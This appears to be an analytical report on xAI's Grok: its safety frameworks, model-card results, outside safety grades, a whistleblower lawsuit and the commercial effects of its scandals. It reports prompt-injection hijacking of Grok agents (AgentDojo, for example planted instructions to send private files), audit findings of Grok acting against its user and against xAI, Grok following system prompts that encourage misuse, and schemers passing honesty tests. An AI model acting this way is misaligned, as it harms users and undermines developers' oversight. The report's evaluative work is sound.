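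The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues dangerous goals its developers never intended. That seems right, because MASK mostly measures whether a model will say something false under pressure, and an obedient model might do so because its instructions call for it. A scheming model could pass by behaving well in tests. The essay's author later wrote that xAI had not replied.

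xAI also presented Grok's availability on X as a safeguard, because the public could scrutinise the bot while the company watched and responded rapidly. Public use does expose faults, as the MechaHitler posts showed, but it exposes them after strangers have been harmed, and xAI had needed 16 hours to respond to those posts. The company wrote in the same framework that its models did "not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings. It was thinking mainly of deception and sycophancy, but six weeks earlier Musk had called Grok "too eager to please".

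### How the law changed the framework

xAI (2025) revised the framework on 30 December to comply with California's new law on advanced AI. It kept both limits and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which includes certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The August version had used more than a hundred deaths. xAI also repeated its claim about the models' good behaviour, a month after Grok's flattery of Musk and one day before he joined in the bikini craze.

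The version in force since 30 June 2026 draws on a European Union code of practice and covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation (xAI, 2026). The company now promises to assess its models fully at least once a year and to report incidents to the authorities where the law requires it. But the new version drops both numerical limits. Instead, xAI says it will release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", and it refers to risk tiers without defining them.

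This describes the process better but makes it harder to check whether xAI followed it. The company may still use exact limits internally, but outsiders can no longer tell whether it exceeds them.

Both revisions followed legal requirements or official codes, whereas ridicule in the summer of 2025 led xAI to set limits that Grok had little trouble meeting. This suggests that legal duties can get xAI to disclose some of what other developers disclose out of embarrassment. xAI wasn't unusual in making these revisions, since other developers were updating their frameworks for the same deadlines.

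### What the later model cards report

xAI became more punctual about model cards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) appeared in the week of that model's release, with testing "largely similar" to Grok 4's. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, although the company had been promoting the model in March. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed in July. The table gives four results from these cards, and in each row a lower figure is better.

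| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered, without jailbreaks | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Malicious multi-step tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% | Not reported |
| Successful hijackings by planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% | Not reported |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% | 0.67%, with new scoring |

The chat results are good, and they are consistent with a company that concentrates on serious harm. xAI said it trained Grok 4.20 to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law, "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries", which is close to what critics of over-refusal have long wanted.

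The AgentDojo results are more worrying. AgentDojo tests models that act as agents, for example by reading a user's email and replying to it. The tester hides an instruction in the material, such as to send private files to a stranger, and records how often the model follows it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. xAI did not print the old figure beside the new one, and wrote that its training was able to "greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system".

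The AgentDojo figure rose sixteenfold from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20, but the Grok 4.20 card does not mention the increase. The two tests may have differed, since Grok 4's result depended on a warning in its system prompt and Grok 4.20 may have had no such warning. The Grok 4.5 card has no AgentDojo result, although xAI described that model as highly agentic.

The fall in lying is also hard to interpret, because for Grok 4.5 xAI stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. That may well be fairer, but nobody can say how much more honest the model became. xAI now treats the score as an indicator rather than a test that a model must pass.

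Other parts of the Grok 4.20 card show more care. xAI ran an automated alignment audit, in which a program puts Grok into detailed scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. Grok acted against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4, and against xAI in 4%, down from 12%. xAI also let unnamed outside testers check an early version for deception and scheming.

xAI published an unflattering result from the same audit. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32% of scenarios, twice Grok 4's rate. The company explained this as a side effect of making Grok follow system prompts better. It is a candid admission, and it bears directly on the MechaHitler posts, because a more obedient model will do more damage the next time somebody adds a bad line to its prompt.

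### Safety results in a sales document

By the summer of 2026, xAI was writing its model cards largely for customers. It stated that the primary purpose of the Grok 4.5 card was to detail the model's capabilities, and the sections on cyber, biological and other safeguards begin on page 19 of 28.

One of the earlier sections covers tasks that xAI's engineers do when they build models, such as auditing training data. Safety researchers want developers to measure how well an AI does these tasks because an AI that speeds up AI research could improve faster than anyone can control it. xAI reported the results under the heading "R&D Enablement", as a reason to use Grok. The measurement is useful either way, but xAI did not say how high a score would be a concern.

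The safety pages contain some encouraging results. On a hacking test that xAI wrote, Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of harmful or borderline requests, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5 and about 23% for Claude Opus 4.8. It refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions. Grok 4.5 would have met the abandoned limit of 1 in 20 if those questions resemble the ones behind that limit. All these results come from xAI's own tests, and rivals may deliberately allow some borderline hacking requests because defenders need the answers. Even so, the figures suggest that xAI has not given up on limiting severe risks.

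xAI issued xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August and corrected several results five days later, including those for hacking, self-harm and honesty. It had added new tests of biology and hacking. It had also dropped a test of whether Grok treats opposing sides of a dispute differently, on which Grok 4.5 had shown bias 20.4% of the time. That is an odd omission for a company that sells its chatbot as the unbiased one. Grok 4.7 has a card too, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*.

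The larger gap is that the cards include little about the products that caused the scandals. xAI published the Grok 4.20 card three months after users had undressed strangers in images with Grok Imagine. The card notes that the model can make pictures through that tool but reports no test of it. When xAI published the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, it had not yet put either model on X. No card published so far appears to report a test of the @grok bot, with its own prompt, in a thread where many people are trying to make it misbehave.

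### How outsiders graded xAI

The best-known independent grades come from the Future of Life Institute. For its 2026 edition, seven academics and campaigners graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, after reviewing its public documents, test results and answers to a questionnaire. The institute averaged their marks on an American school scale, where 4.3 is an A+ and 0 is an F.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July, gave xAI a D with a score of 1.23 and ranked it fourth of seven companies. The reviewers finished scoring in early July, before xAI released Grok 4. In December, xAI ranked fourth of eight, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025). The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave xAI an F with a score of 0.65 and ranked it seventh of nine, ahead of DeepSeek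 and the French company Mistral.

xAI's score fell during a year in which it published far more about safety, so the reviewers weren't simply rewarding paperwork. But the institute had also added indicators for major incidents and military use, and part of the fall may come from that change. xAI's best marks were Ds, for its safety framework and its sharing of information. It failed on current harms, governance and existential safety, which means preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

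The reviewers complained that, on severe risks, xAI had no data on whether its models could automate AI research and no procedure linking a broken limit to a decision about release. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it couldn't consider the new framework or the Grok 4.5 card. Those documents partly answer both complaints, since xAI now calls its evaluations a precondition for release.

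The institute also found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI was one of four companies that did not answer the questionnaire, so the finding may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of safety staff. Still, xAI could have corrected any false impression by answering.

Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A reader who thinks such risks are remote can discount the grade for existential safety, where no company did better than a D+ and six of the nine failed, but that doesn't explain xAI's F for current harms.

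### The safety team and Devin Kim's lawsuit

Former employees told the Washington Post that xAI's safety team was very small during 2025. Such a team can run standard tests, but it would struggle to check every change to a bot that answers the public all day. xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers, but it gives no numbers. The Grok 4.20 audit suggests that by early 2026 at least some staff had time for more than basic safety work.

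In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer who worked on Grok's post-training, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Mullick (2026) reports in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* that Kim says he warned managers about weak safeguards against discriminatory behaviour and the spread of information on weapons of mass destruction. He alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders.

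Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, rather than Musk. He alleges that Ba opposed safety measures because Ba's priority was rapid development. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had publicly responded when Mullick wrote, and no court has tested the claims. If the claims are true, they are especially damaging because xAI had already said, in its August 2025 framework, that it would let staff report breaches anonymously and protect them from retaliation. The June 2026 version doesn't appear to repeat that assurance, though California law protects such employees.

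Kim sued while SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. The month before the lawsuit, former OpenAI staff and safety groups had written to SpaceX investors to get them to consider xAI's safety record.

xAI has also made voluntary commitments. It has agreed to government testing of its models, and in September 2026 it signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it too, so the signature says little about xAI in particular. An auditor with real access could be valuable, however, by finding out how much safety work xAI does without publishing it.

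### Did xAI concentrate or neglect?

Neglect fits the evidence from 2025 better than a deliberate trade-off does. The missing Grok 4 card alone wouldn't prove neglect, since xAI may have tested the model and kept the results to itself. But the company's own admission about how earlier models would behave also points to neglect, as do the small team and, if they are true, Kim's allegations. If xAI had deliberately given up politeness to focus on protection against weapons, it would also have had good reason to say so publicly.

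The record for 2026 is more mixed. xAI's models now refuse most dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and hacking, apparently without becoming overcautious about everything else. This is how a developer should concentrate its safeguards on serious dangers. The AgentDojo result doesn't fit this pattern, because hijacked agents are a serious danger unrelated to humour.

It is harder to show that indifference to scandal caused the neglect. xAI was a young company racing to catch up with larger rivals, and Kim's complaint is about haste, which might lead a company to skimp on safety whatever its brand. Mistral and DeepSeek, which don't market themselves as provocative, scored even lower in the 2026 index. Still, fear of scandal is one of the few commercial pressures that would slow a hurried company down, and xAI seems to have felt less of it than most.

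## Users, advertisers, government buyers and shareholders after the scandals

xAI depends on people who use Grok, businesses that advertise on X or buy AI services, and the US government. Since June 2026, the public has also been able to own part of it by buying shares in SpaceX. None of these groups abandoned the company in large numbers after the scandals, and Grok's app became more popular during the undressing scandal.

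### The rush of downloads in January 2026

The app analytics firm Apptopia estimated that Grok was downloaded about 500,000 times a day in late December 2025 and nearly a million times a day in early January (Kantrowitz, 2026). Similarweb, another analytics firm, estimated that downloads for the whole of January rose 43% from December, to about 16 million, and that monthly users rose 29%, to just over 60 million (AIgazine, 2026). The two firms' figures are compatible because a doubling that lasts only a week or two adds much less than 100% to the monthly total.

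Grok was already growing before the scandal. Apptopia estimates that its share of the US chatbot market rose from 1.9% in January 2025 to 14% in December and 17.8% in January 2026 (The Financial Express, *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share*, 2026). That is an average gain of about one percentage point a month during 2025, then nearly four points in January. Similarweb found that January was Grok's fourth month of growth in a row. The existing trend therefore explains part of the January rise, but probably not all of it.

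The time of year explains less of Grok's rise. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026) describes a general rebound after a weak December, with ChatGPT reaching a record 56 million downloads. But combined downloads of the world's ten most popular apps rose by only 6%, while Grok entered the top ten on Apple's App Store for the first time, in ninth place.

It's harder to say what the new users wanted. Some presumably came to undress people in photographs. Others had read about the scandal and were curious, and others may have come for the ordinary image editing that xAI had just added to X. The restrictions on X may also have sent people to the app, since from 8 January the @grok account made images only for subscribers while the app still edited photographs. But downloads had started to surge at the beginning of the month, so the restrictions can't be the whole explanation. The scandal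 did not drive away more users than it attracted, at least at first.

Grok's income from the app also reached a record. Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* estimates that the app earned $17 million in January after app store fees, a level ChatGPT's app didn't reach until its thirteenth month. The comparison favors Grok, since ChatGPT had to create the market for such apps and Grok could recruit users from X. The amount is also small for a company of this size. Three months at that rate would be $51 million, about 6% of what the AI unit earned in the first quarter of 2026, though the $51 million excludes payments for Grok made through a website or an X subscription.

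### Grok's users after January

AppMagic, another firm that tracks apps, estimated that Grok's downloads then fell nearly 60%, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Social Media Today's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

April's downloads may even have been lower than those before the scandal. AppMagic's figure for April is below the roughly 11 million that Similarweb gave for December, and AppMagic would probably have counted more downloads than Similarweb in December, as it did in January. Comparing two firms' estimates is rough, but it suggests that the scandal had not given Grok a lasting supply of new users.

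Social Media Today links the fall to X's decision to restrict some of Grok's functions to paying users. If that is right, much of January's demand was for free image editing, and xAI lost users by becoming stricter. This would fit the estimate that sexual and other explicit uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic, and it would give xAI a commercial reason to regret the restrictions. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus dated 3 June, SpaceX acknowledged "periods of decreased Grok app downloads and user activity" and attributed such swings to rivals' new models and the timing of product updates, among other things. Both explanations could be true, and neither depends on users having left because the scandals offended them.

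Downloads don't show how many people keep using Grok. SpaceX reported 117 million monthly Grok users in its prospectus, out of 550 million across its services, according to a summary by daily.dev (2026). That is almost twice Similarweb's January figure, presumably because SpaceX includes people who use Grok inside X. Its count may include someone who tags @grok once under a friend's post, so the total is a poor measure of how many people would miss Grok.

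Between January 2025 and January 2026, ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3%, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). Many people were evidently willing to try something other than ChatGPT, but a large number of them chose Gemini, which is more cautious than Grok. Grok's growth in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the public wanted a provocative chatbot.

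By October 2026 Musk was describing Grok Bot, the paid assistant, as the fastest-growing product he had ever seen (Ekonomist, *SpaceX 2026’nın 3. çeyreğinde rekor kırdı*, 2026). He is not a neutral judge, and since Grok Bot is to draw on a model from Anthropic, its popularity wouldn't necessarily mean that users like Grok's own answers. In the same week, Sriram (2026) wrote in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had so far overshadowed SpaceX's AI software, including Grok.

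### Why X earned less than Twitter

In the first quarter of 2026, during the undressing scandal, the SpaceX unit that contains X and xAI had revenue of $818 million. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), this was about a third less than Twitter alone earned in the quarter before Musk took it over. The gap can't be read as the effect of Grok's scandals, because the comparison starts before Grok existed.

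Advertisers began leaving soon after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, a year before Grok existed and well before its first major scandal in May 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, which included that scandal but neither of the two worse ones, the same unit earned $737 million, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). That was already about 40% below Twitter's old level. The unit earned more in the later quarter when Grok was producing images that undressed strangers than it did in the second quarter of 2025, before the MechaHitler scandal.

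The table shows the quarters with available figures. The amount for the third quarter of 2025 is calculated from the 830% growth that Ekonomist reports for the following year.

| Quarter | Revenue of the AI unit | Grok scandal in that quarter | Money from new cloud contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $737 million | "White genocide" replies | Not reported |
| July to September 2025 | About $813 million | "MechaHitler" posts | Not reported |
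| January to March 2026 | $818 million | Undressing scandal | Not reported |
| April to June 2026 | $2.56 billion | None as large | $1.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $7.56 billion | None as large | Most of the total |

These totals combine several kinds of income, so a loss of advertising could be hidden in them. If advertisers had cut their spending by $100 million after the MechaHitler posts while new Grok subscribers paid $100 million more, the total wouldn't have changed. Detecting such a loss would require weekly advertising figures from before and after 8 July 2025 and New Year 2026.

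Granda (2026) calculates in *SpaceX Update*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, that the AI unit produced 17.1% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or 6.7% without advertising. SpaceX's revenue that year was $18.67 billion, so X's advertising must have brought in roughly $2 billion. Twitter had sold about $4.5 billion of advertising in 2021, its last full year as a public company. Advertising had therefore fallen by more than half, but most of the fall came before Grok could have caused it.

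The early departures also make later ones harder to detect. The companies most worried about appearing beside offensive posts had mostly left X before Grok began writing any. Those that stayed, or came back after Trump's re-election, had already decided that they could tolerate Musk or that it was unwise to offend him. X had sued several large advertisers in 2024 over an alleged boycott, which gave others a reason not to leave publicly. A quiet response from this group in July 2025 doesn't show how a more typical group of advertisers would react to a chatbot that praised Hitler.

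SpaceX has warned investors that advertisers generally have no long-term commitment to X, and that offensive material could drive away users and subscribers and damage X's reputation. That lack of commitment lets advertisers respond to a scandal the same day, so they may be the quickest of all the groups to punish xAI.

### The money from rented computers

SpaceX's AI revenue tripled in the second quarter of 2026 and almost tripled again in the third. Most of the new revenue came from letting other AI developers use SpaceX's data centres. *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026), a German market report from onvista, misleadingly attributes the growth to the AI business "around the chatbot Grok".

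xAI had built enormous data centres, known as Colossus, to train and run Grok. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing power. Google and the developer Reflection AI have signed contracts as well. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that such contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the unit's $2.56 billion in the second quarter. In the third, Anthropic's payments alone would have made up about half of the total if it paid the full monthly rate throughout.

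Without the cloud contracts, second-quarter revenue was about $960 million. That is 30% more than a year earlier, provided the earlier figure included little cloud income. This is the best available sign that the older businesses, including advertising on X and subscriptions to Grok, were still growing in the months after the undressing scandal. The same calculation isn't possible for the third quarter, when the purchase of the coding company Cursor also added revenue.

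The contracts reduce how much a Grok scandal can hurt the AI unit. Advertising made up more than half of the unit's revenue in 2025. If it stayed at about $500 million a quarter, it was around 7% of revenue by the third quarter of 2026. A company that advertises on X worries about the post above its ad, but a developer that rents computers in Memphis doesn't appear beside Grok's answers, and few of its customers know or care where its models run.

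Musk had called Anthropic, the largest tenant, "evil" and said that it "hates Western Civilization", according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* (2026). Anthropic sells its models partly on their caution, yet its payments now help to support the developer of a chatbot that Musk created in opposition to such caution. A customer this large could in principle demand better behaviour from Grok, but Anthropic needs computing power badly enough to buy it from a rival, so it is not in a strong position to make demands about a product it doesn't use.

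SpaceX described these deals in its prospectus as making money from "unused compute capacity". A developer struggling to meet demand for its own chatbot would have less capacity to spare. The size of the contracts suggests that outsiders wanted its computers more than Grok, although the company may simply have built ahead of its needs.

Renting out computers also has costs and risks. The AI unit lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. It made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to onvista, but SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI equipment and buildings in those three months. SpaceX warned that some of its computing customers are unprofitable and depend on outside investors to pay their bills.

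Much less is known about businesses that buy Grok itself. SpaceX acknowledged in the prospectus that it has "a limited number of customers" for its AI products compared with some competitors. The scandals could be one reason, but xAI also entered the market later than OpenAI and Google and with a smaller sales operation, so it would have had fewer business customers even without the scandals.

### The Pentagon and the civilian agencies

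The Pentagon announced a contract with xAI within about a week of the MechaHitler posts, and critics understandably saw it as a reward for appalling behaviour. Officials had probably chosen xAI before 8 July, since a department usually takes months to arrange a contract of this kind, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received contracts with the same $200 million ceiling. The Pentagon's decision to go ahead anyway is more revealing, because it could have postponed the announcement, with little downside, until xAI had explained why its chatbot had praised Hitler.

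The undressing scandal did not end the relationship either. Gizmodo reports that by May 2026 xAI and several other AI companies had permission to supply classified military systems. Officials may reason that a model analysing documents on a closed network, with a different prompt and no trolls, won't behave like the @grok account. That is sensible, but a military buyer should still worry about the weaknesses behind the scandals, especially changes to instructions that bypass review and a model that follows whatever instructions it receives.

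The $200 million ceiling is only the maximum that can be spent, and civilian agencies have hardly used Grok. Reuters reviewed the inventories of AI projects that federal agencies published for 2025 and found more than 400 projects that named a supplier. OpenAI was involved in 234 of them, Google in 33, Anthropic in 26 and xAI in three, according to Gizmodo's report on the review.

Fewer than one project in a hundred is a poor result for a company whose owner had worked inside the administration that year. This may be partly because xAI was new to government work, and officials who already had ChatGPT on their computers had little reason to start again with another supplier. Public inventories also generally leave out military and intelligence work, where xAI had its main contract, and they count projects regardless of size, so a few large projects could matter more than many small ones. Still,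 a civil servant who recommends Grok has to defend the choice to colleagues who remember July 2025, which could discourage recommendations even if no one records it as a reason.

Grok's place in government also depends on the rest of SpaceX. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, roughly $3.7 billion, and they rely on its rockets and satellites. The full value of the Pentagon's AI contract would be about 5% of that annual sum. An agency that wanted to punish SpaceX over Grok could easily cancel the chatbot, but it would be reluctant to damage relations with the company that launches its satellites.

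SpaceX also depends on the government. It warned investors that breaking federal contracting rules could get it suspended or debarred from government contracts. It also acknowledged that its standing with agencies may depend on "which political party controls the presidency" or Congress. Because SpaceX bought xAI, a future administration that disliked Grok could threaten a much larger business. SpaceX added that looking too close to the American government could put off foreign buyers. Those buyers might well include the European officials who are already investigating Grok.

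### What SpaceX told its shareholders about Grok

In its prospectus, filed on 20 May 2026, SpaceX warned investors that Grok's Spicy and Unhinged modes could lead to "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", misinformation and harassment. It said these could bring lawsuits, closer regulation and a backlash from advertisers. It also disclosed that authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating whether people had used its AI tools to make nonconsensual deepfakes of minors.

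Such passages are legal disclosures, although reporters often treat them as confessions or predictions. US securities law requires a company that sells shares to describe the important risks it faces, and a company that has described a risk is harder to sue when it happens. Lawyers therefore include almost every risk they can think of. In the same chapter SpaceX warned about collisions with space debris, natural disasters and the chance that cheap nuclear power on Earth would make data centres in orbit pointless. It gave no probability or estimated cost for any of these risks, so readers can't tell from the list whether its managers are seriously worried about Spicy mode or included it as a formality.

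In the amended prospectus, SpaceX wrote that it "could continue to be subjected to claims and investigations" because of Grok's output. By writing "continue", the company acknowledged that this was already happening and was not just a hypothetical risk. It also said that new rules on AI and online content could force it to change its products and could drive away users and customers. After May 2026, SpaceX can hardly claim that it didn't know what these features might do, yet it has chosen to keep selling the product.

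SpaceX's first quarterly report as a public company, released in August, included an accrual of $354 million for lawsuits, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. An accrual is a cost that a company records before it pays. American accounting rules require one when a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate its size, so this figure is a forecast, unlike the risk factors.

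SpaceX's forecast of $354 million in probable litigation losses covers much more than Grok. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists disputes over the sexualized images, privacy in California, patents in Texas, and content moderation in Europe and the United States. Several concern X rather than xAI. SpaceX doesn't seem to have said how much of the total is for Grok, and doing so during a lawsuit would be foolish, because the victims' lawyers would treat the figure as an opening offer.

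The accrual could also be far lower than what Grok will eventually cost. It excludes cases that the company expects to win or whose damages it can't estimate, and Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico sued months later. As it stands, the accrual would cover less than two days of SpaceX's capital expenditure, which was $18.4 billion in the second quarter, or about $200 million a day.

### The complaint about xAI's missing founders

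On 16 June, four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, that SpaceX had disclosed too little about xAI. Most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, and Musk had written that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC said that SpaceX had mentioned neither fact in its amended prospectus.

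SOC argued that these events could have reduced xAI's value. A company that suspects such a loss is supposed to test for impairment by comparing the asset's value in its accounts with what the asset can still earn. SOC found no discussion of whether SpaceX had considered such a test.

The complaint is reasonable, since a young AI company consists largely of the people who know how to build its models. But it is limited evidence of shareholder discontent, because SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already advised others to be careful about buying them. Its objection was also financial, unlike the letter AI safety groups had sent to investors the month before, and did not depend on what Grok had said or drawn.

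The departures could be a result of the scandals, because engineers may not want to be associated with a product known for undressing children in images. They began weeks after the January outcry, but also just as SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI, a time when founders often leave, and during fierce competition for AI engineers. Without statements from the people who left, the timing fits all three explanations about equally well.

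### Why the share price reveals little about Grok

SpaceX sold its shares at $135 each in June, and they reached $211 within days, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports that they had fallen to $125.33 by 4 August. On 20 October they stood at about $150, or 11% above the offer price.

SpaceX's share price in June, August and October is weak evidence of whether the Grok scandals mattered to investors. Fortune attributes the August fall mainly to worry about SpaceX's enormous capital spending, and the October results that raised the price owed most to rented computers. By then investors were also guessing at the terms of a merger with Tesla.

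Grok is too small a part of SpaceX for its troubles to show in the share price. The company was seeking a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, and even the $2.5 billion that Virginia could win by proving a million wilful violations would be about 0.14% of that. By comparison, the shares rose 9.4% on 4 August because investors were looking forward to the company's results, then fell more than 8% that evening once they had read them.

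A large valuation for AI doesn't mean that investors approve of Grok either. Granda found that AI-related terms made up 47% of the prospectus's language about particular parts of the business, although AI had brought in 17.1% of revenue. Investors were buying the shares for the data centres, including some that SpaceX hopes to put into orbit, and because they had faith in Musk. Someone who disliked Grok's posts could still buy the shares for the satellite business.

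Musk is due to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, so shareholders who want a more careful chatbot can do little except sell. Their shares would then go to buyers who are content to own the company that makes Grok.

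## How a brand built against "woke" caution changes the cost of a scandal

Grok's scandals drove away fewer users and buyers than the usual reasoning about chatbots would suggest. One explanation is that a scandal costs a company less when it sells irreverence, and may even earn it money. Whether the scandal makes money depends on how many customers it brings in, how long they stay, and how much courts and regulators make the company pay.

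### Putting a price on a scandal

The reputational effect of a scandal on a company is the value of the customers it gains minus the value of the customers it loses. Subtracting legal costs gives the scandal's net financial effect.

Two hypothetical companies each have $1 billion in annual revenue from their customers. After a scandal, the mainstream company loses 5% of its customers and gains 0.5% in new ones, while the irreverent company loses 1% and gains 3%. The table shows the result for each company, first with a small legal cost and then with a large one.

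| | Mainstream company | Irreverent company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers gained | $5 million | $30 million |
| Customers lost | $50 million | $10 million |
| Reputational effect | −$45 million | +$20 million |
| Net effect with a legal cost of $5 million | −$50 million | +$15 million |
| Net effect with a legal cost of $100 million | −$145 million | −$80 million |

The scandal hurts the cautious company's reputation but helps the irreverent one's. Both still face a legal cost, because a court won't reduce damages just because the defendant's subscribers were amused. The irreverent company profits from its scandal only if that cost stays below $20 million. The maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, 6% of turnover, would cost it $60 million.

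This changes the choice between answering and refusing. An ordinary developer refuses a risky request when *p* × *S*, the chance of a scandal times its cost, is greater than *r*, the goodwill lost by refusing. For the irreverent company, *S* is minus $20 million before legal costs, so *p* × *S* is negative however likely the scandal is. The company therefore never has a reputational reason to refuse, only the law or its own conscience.

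The example favors the irreverent company by assuming that both companies face the same legal cost. Advertising that attracts customers can also help a plaintiff. New Mexico, for example, cites xAI's promotion of "spicy" content to argue that the company could foresee the harm. The percentages are also invented, and nobody outside xAI knows the real ones for Grok. But a company like xAI could end up with similar numbers in at least four ways.

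### Customers who wanted a rude chatbot

xAI advertised Grok as rebellious, so most people who hate crude jokes didn't subscribe and can't cancel when Grok tells one. Its subscribers knew roughly what they were buying.

Customers often punish a brand for even a mild departure from what they thought it stood for. In April 2023, the beer brand Bud Light worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post. Sales fell by 28% over the next three months, and the boycott was stronger in Republican counties, according to *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024). Similarly, some of Grok's subscribers may object more to being lectured by it than to being insulted.

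A brand built against "woke" caution protects a company only from the kind of scandal its customers signed up for. Someone who wants a chatbot that makes fun of politicians hasn't asked for one that recommends putting people in camps. The protection also applies only to people who chose Grok for its manner, and many users probably came because it was built into X or edited pictures for free.

### Attention for a late entrant

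xAI launched Grok a year after ChatGPT, with a weaker model than OpenAI's best. Most people had no reason to think of it at all. The economist Alan Sorensen, whom the Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes, argues that in crowded markets companies worry mainly about getting noticed, and that "any publicity, positive or negative, turns out to be valuable".

Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010), in *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, studied 244 hardcover novels from 2001 to 2003 that had received full-length reviews in the New York Times. They called a review negative if fewer than half of the sentences expressing an opinion were favourable, and measured how much the book's weekly sales jumped after the review. Because they compared each book with its own earlier sales, it didn't matter that the newspaper tends to review books likely to sell anyway.

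Good reviews raised book sales by 32% to 52%. Bad reviews cut sales by about 15% for authors with ten or more earlier books, but raised them by 45% for authors with one earlier book or none. One new author's novel, *Fierce People*, sold more than four times as many copies after a review that included the complaint "He gets by on attitude".

The 45% figure is rough, with a margin of error that runs from no effect to a doubling of sales, and the 15% fall comes from only 23 books. The evidence that bad reviews affected the two groups differently is firmer.

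Berger and colleagues also ran experiments to find out why. They gave 252 people a good or bad review and told them it was about either a new John Grisham thriller or a novel the researchers had made up. When asked immediately, people who had read the bad review were less willing to buy either book. After a long series of other tasks, the bad review still hurt Grisham's book but no longer hurt the unknown one, apparently because people remembered the title but forgot that the review was bad. In another experiment, a bad review made people more aware of the unknown book and somewhat more willing to buy it than if they had read no review.

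A free app costs less to try than a novel, so curiosity should attract people to a chatbot at least as well. But bad reviews of novels usually complain about things like dull characters, and people are less likely to forget why they have heard of MechaHitler than why they have heard of a novel. Berger and colleagues themselves expected very harsh publicity to put most people off. Grok was also never as obscure as a first novel, because Elon Musk owned it. Bad news may still help a famous product by reminding people of it. Michael Jackson's albums sold better when newspapers were reporting child molestation charges against him, although Berger and colleagues called their evidence on this far from conclusive.

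Attention also helps a small company more than a large one, because a small company has fewer customers to lose and more people to win over. If a scandal drove away 10% of a chatbot's users and won over 1% of the people who use its rivals, the effect would depend on the chatbot's market share. In January 2025, Grok had an estimated 1.9% of the American chatbot market, so for every 100 people in that market it would have lost 0.19 users and gained 0.98. A year later, with 17.8%, it would have lost 1.78 and gained 0.82, a net loss from the same public reaction. If notoriety did help Grok, it should help less as Grok grows.

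### When caution is the scandal

Caution can also cause a scandal, although refusing is usually treated as the safe choice. In February 2024, three weeks after Google let its Gemini chatbot make pictures of people, users were sharing historical scenes that showed people of the wrong race, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Critics, including Musk, called the company "woke", and Google stopped Gemini from making images of people, as Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

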